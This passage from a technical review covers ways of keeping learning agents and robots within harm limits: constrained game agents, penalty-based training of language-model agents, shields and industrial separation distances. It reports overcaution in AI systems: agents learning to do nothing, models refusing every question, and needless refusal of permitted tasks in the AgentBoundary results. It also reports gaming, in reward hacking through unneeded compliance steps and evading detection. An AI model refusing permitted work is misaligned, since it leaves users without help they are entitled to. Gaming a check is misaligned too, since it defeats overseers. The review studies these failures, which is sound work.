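The gap between the first two rows is small, about nine episodes in every thousand. The Lagrangian's limit was an average of 0.5 kills per episode, with no instruction to stay below two in any one episode, although Singh and colleagues write that it exceeded "the same budget". Based on the shares in the table, it also killed slightly fewer creatures overall, about 490 per 1,000 episodes compared with about 560 for the per-episode agent. Someone who cares about total kills should prefer the Lagrangian, though with three seeds the difference may be chance.

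The weighted sum's figure of 2.20 looks much worse, but the scores are less closely matched. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to this agent because its score is higher. However, higher scores in this game tend to come with more killing, so we should expect a worse result from an agent that scores 35.3. Weighted-sum agents that scored 32.9 had a worst-tenth mean of only 1.18. Part of the problem may be the gap between the two smallest available weights, which subtract 1 and 3 points per kill, while a kill gains about 2.5. As with the pharmacy robot, a modest change in the penalty can make an agent that usually breaks the rule hardly ever break it.

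Allowing more than one kill per episode did not raise the score. The score was 34.2 with an allowance of one kill, 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four, while the mean number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of the gain in score evidently comes from the first kill.

### The cost in each dilemma

Every method lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16% of the unrestrained agent's score, when it almost eliminated killing. The plain penalty of 10 did about as well as any other method, scoring 31.8 with a kill in about 1% of episodes, while the strict per-episode utility scored 30.9 with practically none. A fixed penalty is enough in this easy case because 10 is four times what a kill gains. The more elaborate objective is useful mainly to a designer who will tolerate some violations but not many at once. Under such an allowance, the per-episode agent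 lost 2.9 points and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7, which is no real difference given the uncertainty.

In Sustainability, the unrestrained agent cut about 5 units of wood too many per episode. The per-episode and Lagrangian agents both scored about 34.5, some 2.5 points below it, but their worst episodes differed much more than in No Killing. In its worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations, while the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. However, Singh and colleagues picked the Lagrangian agent by its score, so a looser average limit may explain part of the gap. They also call this the weaker test. An extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points, barely more than the penalty of 1, so the per-episode agent had little reason to use its allowance. Training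 also collapsed for one seed.

Proportional Force tested almost nothing, because even the unrestrained agent attacked from a distance only about 14 times in a million steps. The per-episode agent scored 36.7, which is within the noise of the unrestrained score. Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate their ethical rule from examples of other agents' episodes. The agent that used this network did worse, scoring 35.2 with no gain in safety. None of the example episodes contained more than one violation, so the network had to extrapolate to episodes with more. At a game score of 40, it rated an episode with three violations above an episode with one.

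### From a game to a pharmacy

All of this comes from a single game, in which a short piece of code can count deaths by comparing the game's records before and after each step. Even there, the detectors miss a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the records within the same step, and they class shooting a distant archer as aggression even when the archer is attacking. A pharmacy has no such records, and a simple detector could not count a robot's insults to customers.

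The per-episode utility also doesn't guarantee that any particular episode will stay within the allowance. Exceeding it in 0.4% of episodes is a good result for a game, but at that rate a robot that ran 1,000 errands a day would exceed it about four times a day. These figures cover only the finished agent, not the kills it made during training.

*Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep harm under a hard cap in every episode, with probability 1, rather than only on average. The agent's state includes how much more harm the cap allows. Singh and colleagues did not test such a method but list it as future work. A hard cap can hold only if the agent always has some way to avoid further harm, and a robot in a crowded shop may not have one.

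## Penalising harmful steps while still rewarding success

A program can't easily detect some harmful actions, such as insulting a customer, but it can easily detect others, such as phoning somebody at midnight or deleting a database. RLVP, a training method that Li and Shi published in July 2026, relies on checks for actions that are easy to detect. It penalises agents built from language models for each forbidden action and gives them an ordinary reward for success.

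They argue for penalties on the grounds that, in most environments, mistakes are easier to detect than progress. A phone log shows that an agent called outside business hours, but not whether a half-finished argument with a bank is going well. Judging that is a large part of what the agent has to learn.

### A penalty on the offending action

Whenever the agent acts, a program compares the action, and the situation just before it, with a list of explicit rules. If the action breaks a rule, the program attaches a penalty of −λ to it. If the action does something the rules require, such as completing the bank's identity check, the program attaches a credit of +β. The attempt as a whole still earns its outcome reward if it succeeds. (Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this λ does not respond to the amount of harm.)

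A language model writes each action as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the penalty lowers the probability of those tokens in that situation. If an agent settles a dispute but makes one call at midnight, it learns to avoid the midnight call, while its other actions still earn credit for the success. In tests on chains of file-handling tasks, combining the same penalties and credits into a single score for the whole attempt doubled the number of episodes the agent needed.

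### When every attempt fails

RLVP also uses *group-relative learning*, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, and many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

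Suppose an agent tries four times to fix a bug and fails every time. In two of the attempts it also deletes a file that it should have kept, and the penalty for this is 1. For simplicity, the table scores each attempt as a whole and leaves out the division:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage without penalty | Penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, deletes a file | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
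| 2, deletes a file | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

Without the penalty, all four attempts earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. The penalty makes the average reward −0.5, and the agent learns to delete fewer files but learns nothing about fixing the bug.

More generally, the agent can learn from a group only if the rewards in it vary. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ (phi) the sum of an attempt's penalties and credits, and w the weight on Φ. The variance of the combined reward is then

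Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w² Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ)

If all attempts fail or all succeed, O is constant and only the middle term remains, which is 0.25 in the example. That term would be zero if all four attempts had deleted a file, or if none had.

The last term, the covariance, can cause a problem when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. If attempts 1 and 2 had fixed the bug by deleting the file, each would have a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the two failures, and the agent would again learn nothing from the group. RLVP reduces this problem by normalising the outcome rewards and the rule scores separately, and by applying the penalty only to the deletion.

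Groups without variation are common. On the file-handling tasks, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned nothing in 65% of training steps when it received only the outcome reward. A rival method that discards such groups and samples new ones reduced this to 54%, but had to generate 5.6 times as many episodes. Adding penalties and credits reduced it to 8%. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to obey several checkable instructions at once, addresses the same problem by mixing high-quality and exploratory answers in each group so that the answers differ.

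The effect is clearest where the agent never succeeds. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software, a task so far beyond it that it never fixed one. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of the increase was inevitable because the credits rewarded editing and testing, but the agent also repeated fewer failed commands and made fewer untested edits, both of which were penalised.

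### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid violations by working carefully or by doing nothing. In the table, attempts 3 and 4 have the same positive advantage whether the agent searched for the bug or typed nothing. If three attempts delete a file and the fourth does nothing, the penalties average −0.75, and only the idle attempt has a positive advantage. Enough groups like this will teach the agent to stop working. The outcome reward cannot prevent this until at least one attempt succeeds.

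If the designer gives no reward for success, inaction is the best possible policy, because no agent can score above zero and an agent that does nothing always scores zero.

Li and Shi tested this on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with five different signals, running each three times. With only a penalty for steps that produced an error, the share of theorems the model proved fell to essentially zero in all three runs. With the three signals without a penalty, it kept proving theorems in every run. With a penalty and a credit for progress combined, it collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third.

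The test was harsh because errors in proofs are honest mistakes, and it is hard to prove much without making any. An agent penalised for deleting databases can do far more without incurring the penalty. The experiment confirms that a penalty alone can lead to inaction, but designers can't tell from it how often an agent must succeed for the outcome reward to prevent this.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

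One of the four rules Li and Shi draw from these experiments is that designers should penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress. If each unproductive step carries a penalty, the agent can minimise its penalties by taking no steps. In the file-handling tasks, even a small penalty for episode length slowed the agent's learning. A drawback of this rule is that the pharmacy robot would again receive no penalty for stepping around a customer who has fainted.

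The outcome reward must remain the agent's main reason to act, and the penalty should only influence how it acts. Otherwise, the agent can learn to avoid the penalty by doing nothing, which is the inaction trap.

Each penalty also needs a matching credit. An agent can avoid calling the bank too early either by completing the required authentication first or by never calling. Neither course is penalised, so a credit for completing the authentication gives the agent a reason to prefer the useful one. Credits can also give an agent a reason to collect them needlessly, as with Quixote's agent in the bank doorway. RLVP gives credit only for obligations that are still outstanding, but agents that kept training on penalties and credits after mastering the rules still drifted towards long episodes full of unnecessary compliance. The designer therefore phases out both once the agent reliably keeps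 the rules. Li and Shi consider this safe, although an agent that then trains on success alone has an incentive to relearn any violation that helps it succeed.

Finally, the agent must be able to find the required action and must not be able to fool the check. It must find the action because training can only reinforce what it tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. Even with the rule in its instructions, the model never read the access file, so it never earned the credit for doing so, and every method based on reward alone ended with zero success. A single scripted demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%. RLVP therefore begins training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

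To test whether a less rigid check would work, they replaced the rules with a judge, which was the same language model that was being trained. In a customer-service task, the judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. But the agent trained with this judge never succeeded, and it broke rules about two and a half times as often as an agent trained with explicit rules. They attribute this to the false flags, because a judge that stayed fixed during training failed in the same way.

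The explicit rules did not do especially well in this comparison either. Their task success averaged 0.33 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. Both the rules and the judge supplied only penalties here, not the matching credits, so the result fits the third rule quite well.

### Does the full method preserve success?

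The best evidence comes from the simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, which agents rewarded only for outcomes had learned to solve. In these tasks, agents must check preconditions, read a file before changing it, and avoid repeating a request that someone has just refused. With penalties, credits, demonstrations and phasing out, nearly 100% of episodes were free of violations and task success remained high. This held for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not become passive.

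When Li and Shi kept the penalty but removed the credit or the demonstrations, agents no longer consistently succeeded while behaving well. Removing the credit also slowed learning.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of runs in its main comparison. The chart's title gives three seeds, but its caption and the text give five. The discrepancy hardly affects the contrast with outcome-only agents, which broke a rule in almost every episode. It matters more for judging how reliable the full method is, because three good runs are weaker evidence than five.

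According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, programming, experiments and writing while the authors directed it by voice. This may explain why the discrepancy was not corrected. Li also works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills, file complaints and cancel subscriptions for consumers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pine.ai aims consumer AI agent at complex customer service interactions* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in showing that such agents can be trusted. None of the experiments used live phone calls, and Li and Shi say that testing on them is the most important next step.

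For TerminalBench, the violation counts need to be read alongside task success and the amount of work done. These are averages for Qwen3-4B over five seeds:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The penalised agents issued far fewer destructive commands, with no overlap between the two sets of runs. They also did more work, so they did not avoid penalties by doing nothing. They committed about 0.05 violations per productive action, compared with about 0.9 for agents rewarded only for outcomes.

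However, the agents solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty. The paper describes the success rates as statistically equal, though the runs varied too much to show whether they differed. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations suggests the penalty could have done anything from lowering the success rate by 12 percentage points to raising it by 7. The benchmark shows that the penalty reduces harm, but not whether a capable agent would still succeed as often on hard tasks.

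One experiment suggests that training an agent with rules might make it less successful at its task. In simulated airline customer service, the training reward of an agent rewarded only for outcomes rose from 0.09 to 0.50 over 20 rounds. For an agent trained with rules about what the airline allows, such as not changing a basic-economy reservation, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.35.

### Harms that the rules do not describe

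The airline task was difficult because the agent had to work out which of several permitted changes a customer wanted. Explicit rules can exclude invalid changes, but writing a rule that identified the right one would amount to solving the task in advance. General rules did much worse on this task than rules specific to the airline. When the agent had to "confirm before calling" a tool, it learned to comply in the easiest way, by avoiding risky calls altogether, and stopped being useful within a few rounds. But on the file-handling tasks, where reading before writing was part of the job, three general rules based on whether a tool reads, changes or tests something worked almost as well as rules written by hand.

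RLVP penalises only harms that a program can detect, and people still have to identify those harms in advance. For example, it would not penalise an agent for bullying a customer into accepting a settlement, because that produces no error code. As with any penalty, the agent may also learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the harm.

Fixed penalties can also fail when a task has several limits. *CAPO* (2026) reports that agents trained by group comparison with fixed penalties became more accurate in some settings but did not stay within their limits across different kinds of task. Each training step changes the agent's success and all of its violations at once, so a penalty that was large enough earlier in training may later be too small.

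*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) objects to treating a violation as a penalty to be weighed against success. It proposes leaving any attempt that breaks a rule out of the comparison entirely, rather than counting it as a low-quality success, so that success can't outweigh a violation. If a coding agent fixes a login bug but goes beyond the files it may edit, it earns nothing for the quality of its fix. But if we apply this to the four failed attempts at fixing a bug, only the two without a deletion remain, both with a reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing, not even to stop deleting files.

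### Inaction despite a reward for success

A reward for success does not always prevent inaction. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied language models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose λ for a wrong one, and get 0 for declining to answer. If the model has probability p of being right, it should answer whenever

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

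With λ = 4, it should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Answering an easy question is then worth 0.75 on average, and answering a hard one is worth −3.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.375 per question. Answering everything averages about −1.4, and declining everything gets 0.

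Training can end with the model refusing to answer any question. Its tendency to answer is partly shared across all questions, so penalties on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no reward for correct answers. Training usually also includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this term's effect also weakens as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.4 towards 0, so the training curve shows steady improvement.

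They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three seeds. When forced to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

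They deliberately chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and the collapse does not occur without it. But an agent that starts out making many heavily penalised mistakes is in a similar position. If most of its early attempts at difficult jobs end in penalties, it may stop attempting easy jobs too.

Che and colleagues also show that dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the designer's choice of penalty. In a group of four where three attempts decline and one answers wrongly, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. The wrong answer's advantage is then −1.73 for any value of λ, while a lone correct answer gets +1.73. Training therefore penalises a mistake exactly as much as it rewards a success, and the model learns to answer once it is 50% confident, when the designer wanted 80%. If a designer normalises penalties, as Li and Shi do, doubling the penalty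 for a grave violation may likewise change little.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report how confident it is. Once the model is in use, the designer discards answers below a chosen confidence. This works for trivia because a wrong answer in training hurts nobody, but an agent shouldn't have to take a harmful action, such as deleting a database, to find out how confident it was.

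### Needless refusal

An agent that never does anything is easy to notice. Agents built from language models are more likely to do ordinary work but refuse permitted tasks that look dangerous.

Safety training sometimes causes this directly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests in writing and then tested with access to a tool. Three of them used the tool less for harmful requests and still made 94.9–99.0% of the harmless calls they should have made. Two others, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stopped calling the tool for harmless requests. The experiment used one run per model, so it's hard to say why the models differed.

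Earlier refusals in the same conversation can have a similar effect. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused no regular tasks at first, but refused 14.8% of them after the researchers placed 20 examples of refusals before the task. Qwen3-30B's refusal rate stayed below 1%. An agent that has correctly refused a series of malicious requests may therefore be more likely to refuse a legitimate one that follows.

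Needless refusal is harder to measure in capable agents, because an agent may fail at a permitted task for lack of skill. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four versions of each task, which have the same tools and nearly the same steps but differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. The paper counts a failure as needless refusal only if a safe way to finish existed and the record shows that the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step because it misjudged the risk or its permission.

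These are some of their results on 1,000 sets of tasks:

| Agent | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Acted safely on forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The first column includes failures from lack of skill as well as refusals. But the uncensored version of Qwen, which refuses much less often, completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so most of the ordinary version's failures were probably refusals. The uncensored version also carried out far more of the forbidden tasks. Kimi K3 completed twice as many permitted tasks as GPT-5.5 and was equally safe on the forbidden ones, so GPT-5.5's caution did not make it safer in this comparison. Yang and colleagues made the permitted tasks look risky on purpose,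 so we should expect much less refusal in everyday work.

They also tried to correct the problem without retraining the agents. A separate 14-billion-parameter model reads the agent's reasoning before each action and rewrites it if the agent is about to do something forbidden or refuse something permitted. Across ten agents, this raised completion of risky-looking permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5's completion of the permitted tasks rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, while its safety on the forbidden ones stayed at 99.5%. However, its safety score over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the correction also removed some refusals that were worth keeping.

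## Preventing harm by physical robots

Harrison and Riedl trained a simulated agent on the pharmacy errand for 200,000 episodes. At ten minutes per errand, a real robot would need almost four years of nonstop training to complete that many, and its early random actions would include grabbing medicine and bumping into customers.

In a simulation, anyone the robot knocks over is reset before the next episode starts. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) notes that such resets do not demonstrate physical recovery. The designer of a real robot therefore has to prevent harm during training as well as afterwards.

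Physical harm also depends on quantities, such as speed and distance, that rules of conduct usually leave out. "Hand the customer the medicine" describes a polite action, but a robot arm can do it at 0.2 or 2 meters per second. The arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has 100 times as much energy at the higher speed. A judge that reads only the sentence gives both movements the same score. Whether the arm hits the customer depends on how far away the customer is and how quickly the arm can stop.

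### Building a shield

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to calculate a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The model has to include everything that could happen next, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model allows. It finds every situation from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the rule. An action is safe if it leads to one of these situations whatever the surroundings do.

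For example, a robot carries medicine down a hospital corridor one square wide while a person approaches from the other end. The robot can travel at 0, 1 or 2 squares per step and change its speed by at most 1 each step. The person may stand still or walk one square towards the robot. The robot must not be moving when no free square is left between them.

The program can work backwards from this rule:

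- Stopping is always safe, but the robot can stop at once only from speed 1.
- Traveling at speed 1 can use up two free squares, one for the robot and one for the person. One must remain, so the robot needs at least three.
- Traveling at speed 2 can use up three free squares. Three must remain so that the robot can slow down in the next step, so it needs at least six.

A robot that is now at speed 1 therefore has these options:

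| Free squares | Stop | Stay at speed 1 | Speed up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 to 5 | Safe | Safe | Blocked |
| 1 or 2 | Safe | Blocked | Blocked |

The shield has to stop the robot from speeding up when five free squares separate it from the person, even though that step alone can't cause a collision. Two squares would remain if the person stepped forward, but the robot could slow only to speed 1 in the next step, and the two of them might close the gap while it was still moving.

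The water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues use as an example works the same way. It holds up to 100 liters, water can flow in at up to 2 liters per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 liters, because another 6 liters could flow in before the valve is allowed to close.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent propose an action and replace that action if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one. If the robot with five free squares ranks speeding up first, followed by staying at speed 1, the shield rejects speeding up as unsafe and keeps the robot at speed 1.

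### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation.

Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the surroundings can do. If the person in the corridor runs at two squares per step, a robot at speed 1 with three free squares can still be moving when they collide. The same can happen at normal walking speed if the sensor reports three free squares when there are only two.

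The guarantee also doesn't cover finishing the errand. If the person stops to talk in the middle of the corridor, the robot waits until the conversation ends.

In some environments, no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid with a slippery cliff, where an agent may slide into lava. The paper's tool calculates the lowest achievable probability that this ever happens, and the designer sets a threshold for the shield.

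Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields only in simulation. In two grid worlds, one with a moving opponent, only agents without a shield incurred penalties for violations. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents performed at least as well as the others and often learned faster, probably because they spent less time making disastrous mistakes. But these worlds were small, and the grid-world shields used an exact model of the surroundings, which nobody has for a place like a hospital.

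### Why the shield has to stay on

An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Suppose the corridor robot has two free squares left and proposes to speed up, but the shield makes it stop. In one of the training schemes that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent credits the resulting reward to the action it proposed. "Speed up" and "stop" then earn the same reward, so their Q-values converge and the robot has no reason to prefer stopping. If someone removes the shield, the robot may accelerate into the person.

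Giving the agent a list of safe actions doesn't solve this. The agent never tries the blocked actions, so their Q-table entries stay at their initial guesses, which may be higher than the values of the safe actions.

The designer can instead subtract reward whenever the shield intervenes, so that the agent learns to avoid unsafe actions without ever carrying them out. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still choose some unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on in this case too.

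Singh and colleagues, citing Ghasemi and Crowley, object that shielding "leaves the safety in the machinery rather than the agent". This matters if the shield can fail or if someone copies the policy to another robot. The objection is weaker in factories, where safety has always been built into the machinery and nobody expects a robot arm to be safe on its own.

### How factories trade speed for distance

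Industrial robots that work near people often use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops as someone approaches. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes it with three zones. The robot works at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red zone.

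The formula for the necessary distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formula into a normative annex, which makes it part of the standard's requirements. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as

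S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person can cover before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

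Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a version for a robot that brakes evenly:

S = 1.6 × (t + v/a) + v × t + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its deceleration, t is the reaction time, and C now includes the sensor's measurement error. The standard assumption is that the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 meters per second.

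Suppose the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the deceleration is 5 m/s² and C is 0.2 meters. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 0.48 meters and the robot 0.2 meters, so the required distance, including C, is 0.88 meters. At 0.5 m/s it would be about 0.6 meters, and at 2 m/s it would be 1.6 meters.

This works like a shield but uses a formula instead of a model, and it fails in the same way if someone moves faster than the formula assumes. A person who runs at 3 m/s covers 0.9 meters before the robot stops, so the robot would need 1.3 meters of separation.

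The distance a robot must keep from people depends heavily on how well it brakes. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 meters for an arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for errors in the person's position or for reaching hands. The calculation assumes that the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 centimeters. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimeters, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 meters.

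### What the distance costs in output

In the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot stops when someone is closer than a distance d₀ and runs at full speed when everyone is farther away than d₁. In between, it runs at this fraction of full speed:

(d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

With d₀ at 0.88 meters and d₁ at 1.88 meters, the robot moves at half speed when a person is 1.38 meters away. If someone stands at that distance for six minutes of every hour and inside the stopping distance, d₀, for another three, the robot loses six minutes of work per hour, or 10% of its output.

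A larger stopping zone lets the robot move faster without having to brake harder, but passers-by walk into it more often and stop the robot. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is set up.

Bajrami and colleagues used cameras to record where people went over several shifts in two working robot cells at two companies. They calculated how many stops each possible zone would have caused and recommended the one with the smallest expected loss of time. In one cell this reduced the stopping distance from 1.744 to 1.435 meters. The cameras never controlled the robot, so a camera error could lead to a bad recommendation but could not switch off a safety device.

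Output rose by 9% on average across the two cells, which suggests that the old settings had kept output about 8% below what the cells could produce. This result comes from real robots in ordinary production, but there were only two cells and most of the data are confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new zones.

Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that continually recalculates its safety zones. It shortened tasks by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones, but under idealized perception. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) trace some unnecessary stops to the assumption that people walk at a constant speed. They use the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person would get while the robot stops.

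Factories may still not want these improvements. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company, partly because any change to an approved safety setup requires a new risk assessment.

### Training robots under harm limits

A shield for the corridor has to handle only a few dozen situations. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" directly into movements, and nobody can list every situation it may face in a home.

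Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained such a model with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit on average harm. They used a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes and three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in the home. Each violation adds 1 to the cost of an episode. The five kinds of violation are:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
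- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife at the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

They compared their model with one that only imitated expert demonstrations, one trained further on task reward alone, and one trained with fixed penalties:

| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
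|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Fixed penalties | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Harm limit | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Compared with training on task reward alone, the harm limit reduced total cost by about 84% and raised success by about 3 percentage points. (The paper's figure of 3.85% is a relative increase.) Avoiding these violations evidently helps the robot finish its task, since a robot stuck in a corner can't fetch anything.

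But the robot still averaged eight violations per fetching episode. Its limit allowed this because Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the 43 violations averaged by the model trained on task reward alone, which is between 8 and 9. The worse the comparison model behaves, the more violations such a limit allows.

None of the five violations involves a person, so the results show that the robot handles furniture and crockery better, but not that it is safer for people nearby.

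The model also behaved well when given impossible tasks. It averaged a cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained on task reward alone, which kept colliding with things. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's safety is largely independent of its success, but their own test is less clear. The correlation between cost and success was −0.18 (p = 0.014), which they treat as no correlation because they chose a 1% significance threshold. It would be significant at the more common 5% threshold.

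The robot had to meet hazards in training to learn to avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its safety cost when finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Giving a robot this much practice with knives and stoves is acceptable only in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration among the weaknesses of earlier constrained training. It has the robot practice inside a learned video model that predicts the results and safety costs of the robot's actions.

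*ShieldVLA* (2026) presents a training method that learns to estimate which situations the robot can still keep safe. It trains the robot to do its task in those situations and to recover when it gets close to an unsafe one. This avoids constantly trading reward against penalties for unsafe behavior. The paper reports 57% lower penalties than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

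### Filters for learned movements

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training makes safety a soft objective, so the robot's behavior still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs. The paper adds a layer that checks movements while the robot is working.

Filters of this kind often use a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the robot may approach an unsafe region. In a simple version, the robot's speed toward an obstacle may not exceed a constant times the distance between them. With a constant of 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a meter away, but only 0.2 m/s from 10 centimeters. If the model outputs a movement that exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with the most similar movement that doesn't.

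*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter, without retraining, to the robot's whole body and anything it was holding. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success also rose.

Checking only the next movement can make a robot take long detours or get stuck in front of an obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) presents a method that corrects whole planned paths. On SafeLIBERO, the method completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for a filter that checked single actions, and its collision avoidance rate was 82.8%, compared with 77.9%. Planning ahead seems to improve task completion more than collision avoidance. *VLA-Stem* (2026) likewise finds that a lower collision rate doesn't necessarily mean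 more completed tasks.

A filter also has to detect the obstacle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the true positions of objects from the simulator with filters that relied on images and language. Both kinds reduced collisions, but the second kind still had high collision rates when the robot was grabbing objects or wiping a surface.

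In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang (2026) tested three vision-language models on classifying whether a robot was safely separated, in contact or about to collide. The best model score on either of the two tasks was 56% on a measure that counts both missed dangers and false alarms, while a human expert scored 74%. A factory's laser scanner measures distance directly, without interpreting the scene.

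### Successful but unsafe

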